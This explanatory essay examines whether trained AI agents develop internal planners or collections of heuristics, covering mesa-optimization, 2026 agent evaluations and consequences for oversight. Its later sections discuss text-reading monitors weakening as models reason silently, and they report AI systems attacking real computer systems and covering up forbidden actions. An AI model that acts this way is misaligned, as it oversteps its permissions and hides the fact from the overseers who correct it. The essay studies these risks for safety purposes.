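Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching. Training a network is a search through possible settings of its parameters. If training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer. One example is a trained network that uses a world model to search for plans.

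Their main argument compares the benefit of searching during training with the benefit of searching afterwards. They measure search in bits, where each bit halves the number of policies still under consideration. Suppose that training can supply $P$ bits in total. It spends $f(x)$ of them on building an internal search that contributes $x$ bits whenever the network runs. The rest go into tuning heuristics, and training has to divide them among $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. The internal search can put all of its $x$ bits into whichever situation comes up. Training does best if it chooses the $x$ that maximises

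$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

For example, let $P$ be 1,000 and $f(x)$ be $10x^2$, so that each improvement to the search costs more than the last.

| Kinds of situation | Bits per situation from heuristics alone | Best strength of internal search | Bits per situation with that search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.5 | 100.25 |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 200 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

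With 10 kinds of situation, an internal search adds almost nothing. With 200 or more, training should spend everything on it.

Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The model depends heavily on how one counts $N$, which they admit is vague. $N$ can be much smaller than the number of situations an agent might meet. Tetris has an astronomical number of states, but its $N$ is small because one rule with six features plays well in most of them. Nobody has measured $N$ for office work or programming.

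The argument from compression does not need a varied environment. For a single maze with 10,000 junctions and two exits from each, a list of the correct turns takes 10,000 bits, while a program that can find its way through any maze might be shorter. If training strongly favours short descriptions, it could produce a general path-finder from that one maze. This works only if the task has structure to exploit, so a network that has to memorise random labels gains nothing from searching.

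Other features of training favour heuristics. A network that has to answer quickly does better if the answers are worked out in advance. Training also changes a network in small steps, most of which have to improve its performance, and a partly built search algorithm may be useless. Memory, however, helps a planner, because it can store intermediate results and continue the calculation later. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that learning to predict people could produce a planner, since people often plan and the network might reuse the machinery that predicts their plans to make its own choices.

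The paper contains no experiments, and later evidence for its forecast is mixed. The forecast fits the Sokoban agent well, since that agent had a memory and faced varied puzzles and permanent mistakes. It partly fits chess. Hubinger and colleagues expected that a network without built-in search would need something like an internal tree search to play well. Researchers have since found that one strong network looks ahead, but not that it searches a whole tree. The forecast fits arithmetic worst. A short general procedure can solve endless possible sums, so compression should favour it, but Llama 3 relies on narrow rules. One possible reason is that a network answering without written working has little time to compute.

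The essay *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency* describes how a planner might develop from heuristics, using the example of a network that learns to play platform games. If only the height of the character's jump varies between levels, the network can measure the height and adjust its rules in a fixed way. If abilities and hazards combine, there are soon too many cases to memorise, since twenty of them make 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. The network then needs a way to revise its rules during play, which requires some standard of success. At first it experiments. But an experiment can kill the character, so a network that predicts the result first does better, and prediction requires a simple world model. Planning comes later, once the network can model the particular level it is in.

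The essay then argues that planning eventually dominates the heuristics. It calls this whole account highly speculative, and none of the experiments on networks has followed such a sequence from beginning to end. Its most useful idea is that mistakes with serious consequences create the pressure to predict. Where mistakes do little harm, an agent could go on experimenting and never reach the later stages.

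### Planning as a learned social pattern

A contrary view is that people themselves do little long-term planning with a world model. A pupil about to leave school may look at universities because everyone around them is doing so. Someone who orders a cake a week before a party may have picked up the habit from others, and needs to believe only that an order leads to a delivery. On this view, it would be hard for a brain to learn such behaviour from its results, because the cake arrives a week after the order, with many other actions in between. The habits look like planning because people have kept and copied the ones that brought success. The role of a company founder, for instance, comes with a long-term goal and habits for pursuing it.

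If this is right, planning is a collection of separate skills, and there may be no compact core of agency for training to find. An AI system that learned from human behaviour could pick up these skills one at a time, which would make its planning less likely to develop as a hidden process with its own goal.

The evidence for this view is mostly introspection, which is a poor guide to mechanisms. People also have to adapt habits to new circumstances, which may involve some planning. And the view applies better to models that only imitate text than to models also trained on whether they complete a task, since that training can reward strategies no person has demonstrated. In 2026, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. The model can't have copied those solutions, though it may have found them by combining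 familiar methods.

If the social view is right, an agent's success at long-term tasks is weaker evidence that it plans far ahead. A year-long project can consist of familiar routines, each of which determines what the agent does next.

### Tools and retries as substitutes for prediction

An agent that can run code, read the error messages and try again doesn't have to predict everything its code will do. Suppose a job requires 20 changes to a program, and the agent's first attempt at each is right 80% of the time. If any mistake ruins the job, the agent succeeds with probability $0.8^{20}$, or about 1%. If tests catch every mistake and the agent can make three independent attempts at each change, its chance of success is

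$$(1-0.2^3)^{20}\approx 0.85.$$

The agent's knowledge of programming is the same in both cases. An observer who saw only the 85% figure could easily overestimate how well the agent predicts the effects of its changes.

The test environment acts as a model that the agent consults outside its own network. This model is exact because the agent runs the real program or a copy of it. But it helps only if the tests detect the agent's mistakes, the agent can undo them, and each new attempt differs from the last. If the agent has misunderstood the request, every attempt may fail for the same reason, and any tests the agent wrote itself may pass anyway.

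Retries are much less useful when a step is irreversible, feedback is sparse, or the goal is unfamiliar. An agent can't rehearse sending an email to a customer, and a sales plan may show results only after six months. With an unfamiliar goal, the agent may have no routine to start from and no test for success. In all three situations, the agent needs either some ability to predict or a way to avoid the problem, which simple rules can sometimes provide. "Make a backup before deleting anything" makes a deletion reversible, and "ask the user before sending" leaves the prediction to a person.

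### What the agents of late 2026 reveal

By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They could hardly do this without keeping track of a changing project and knowing what common commands do, so their success is good evidence of state-tracking and a partial world model. It is weaker evidence of a broad world model, because software usually comes with tests, error messages and saved earlier versions, which can help agents correct mistakes they did not predict.

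Agents do worse on open-ended tasks, where success is harder to check. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI. None of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. According to Epoch AI's page *Kelly Hong*, frontier models in an earlier round of these tests, in October, handled well-defined tasks reliably but failed in more open-ended ones. A collection of learned routines might well fail in this way, but so might a planner that couldn't tell good work from mediocre work, so the results don't show that the models lack a world model or don't plan.

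Even extensive experimenting may not be enough on open-ended tasks. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments but achieved at most 15% of the human method's improvement. When trials are expensive and there are many possible ideas, an agent has to predict which ideas are worth trying.

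Results from games are mixed. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence that models learned from experience when they played a complex board game repeatedly. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by October the best models were winning more than 90% of games of Slay the Spire, a strategy game, at its basic difficulty. The best models had struggled with the game six months earlier. This improvement was between generations of models, so it doesn't show that any model learned by playing.

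The best evidence against pure trial and error comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts a model in unfamiliar environments. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that GPT-6 Astra used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. A model that tried actions blindly would need far more of them, so Astra must be inferring a good deal about each environment from a few observations. The result doesn't show whether it compares possible plans.

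Developers can't count on reading such plans in the text that models write while they work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor them are weakening. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, cites AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra, without any written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

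Networks can therefore do much more internal computation than before, which removes one obstacle to an internal planner. But the result doesn't show that Astra has such a planner. A network that has learned a shortcut may quickly solve a problem that takes a student 40 minutes. Mathematics problems also involve no environment that responds to actions, so solving them is little evidence of a learned transition function. The result shows that a model may have reasoned at length even if it wrote nothing down.

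### Forecasts for particular deployments

The forecasts in this table are inferences from the theorems and experiments described so far. None of those works tested them, and the confidence levels are rough judgements.

| Deployment conditions | Expected internals | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal, quick feedback and easy correction | Task-specific rules with a little state-tracking | High |
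| One game or puzzle in which mistakes are permanent | Many learned rules and some look-ahead | Medium |
| Software work with tests, error messages and backups | Detailed state-tracking and a partial world model of common commands and edits, with tests replacing other predictions | Medium |
| Many different goals in a stable environment, with high success on the long ones | A recoverable world model of whatever those goals depend on | High |
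| Unfamiliar goals, irreversible steps and no rehearsal | A partial world model that the agent consults before risky steps, or general rules of caution | Medium if the agent succeeds reliably, otherwise low |
| Long projects whose results arrive late | Learned professional routines, with planning over shorter periods | Low |
| Any of these conditions | Stable goals of the agent's own | No forecast from competence alone |

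An evaluator could check the forecast for software agents by having an agent predict the result of each test before running it. Accurate predictions on unfamiliar programs would be evidence of a partial world model. The evaluator could then remove the tests. A large drop in performance would mean the agent had been relying on them instead of predicting the results.

### Consequences for oversight

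Richens and colleagues hope that people can extract a world model from an agent. A program could then run each plan the agent proposes through the model and reject any that was too likely to cause harm.

Small errors in the model would limit how far anyone could trust such a check. Suppose a plan has 50 steps, and the extracted model gives each one a 99.9% chance of being safe. The whole plan then appears to have a 95% chance of being safe. If the true chance for each step is 98.9%, the chance for the whole plan is only 58%. The model also has to represent the relevant harm. A model of a building that leaves out the people in it can't show whether a plan would injure them.

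A world model also makes an agent more capable of pursuing the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. Its developers then put it in mazes with blue doors and red objects. A planner that had learned to seek red things would go efficiently to a red object instead of the door. An agent with only heuristics might wander or get stuck. If given real power, the planner would be more dangerous than the heuristic agent, but anyone who knew its goal could predict what it would do.

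If an agent runs on a collection of heuristics, overseers have no single objective to look for. The collection may also be too large to summarise. Testing the rules one by one wouldn't reveal how they interact, and a thousand rules form almost 500,000 pairs. In new conditions, the agent's behaviour depends on which rules apply, so its failures are hard to foresee. Those failures are less likely to add up to a sustained effort towards one harmful end, but a single bad action can still do serious damage.

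Richens and colleagues favour explicit world models as a precaution, whereas Hubinger and colleagues suggest training many separate systems on restricted tasks, to make training less likely to produce a planner. A company that wants to sell a general-purpose agent would find it hard to restrict tasks in this way.

Observers can't tell from a real incident alone whether the system was planning or acting out of habit. Lindsey (2026) mentions in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. A cover-up might follow from a plan to avoid being stopped. It might also be a habit that the model picked up from human text, or one that training accidentally rewarded. Developers need to know which it was, because removing one bad habit would do little to fix a planner with the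 wrong goal.

Such investigations are one reason Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of its models, has changed its priorities. The team used to aim mainly for a full account of a network's mechanisms, but Lindsey writes that it now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more.

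Some newer tools read a model's activations while it works. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present an improved method for identifying the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. In preliminary tests, it found the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did. This is evidence about state-tracking, but a list of concepts would not by itself show that the model was comparing plans. A monitor could be useful even if we don't know whether the model compares plans, as long as some pattern in the activations reliably accompanies bad behaviour. However, a pattern that holds in the developers' tests may not hold in new conditions.
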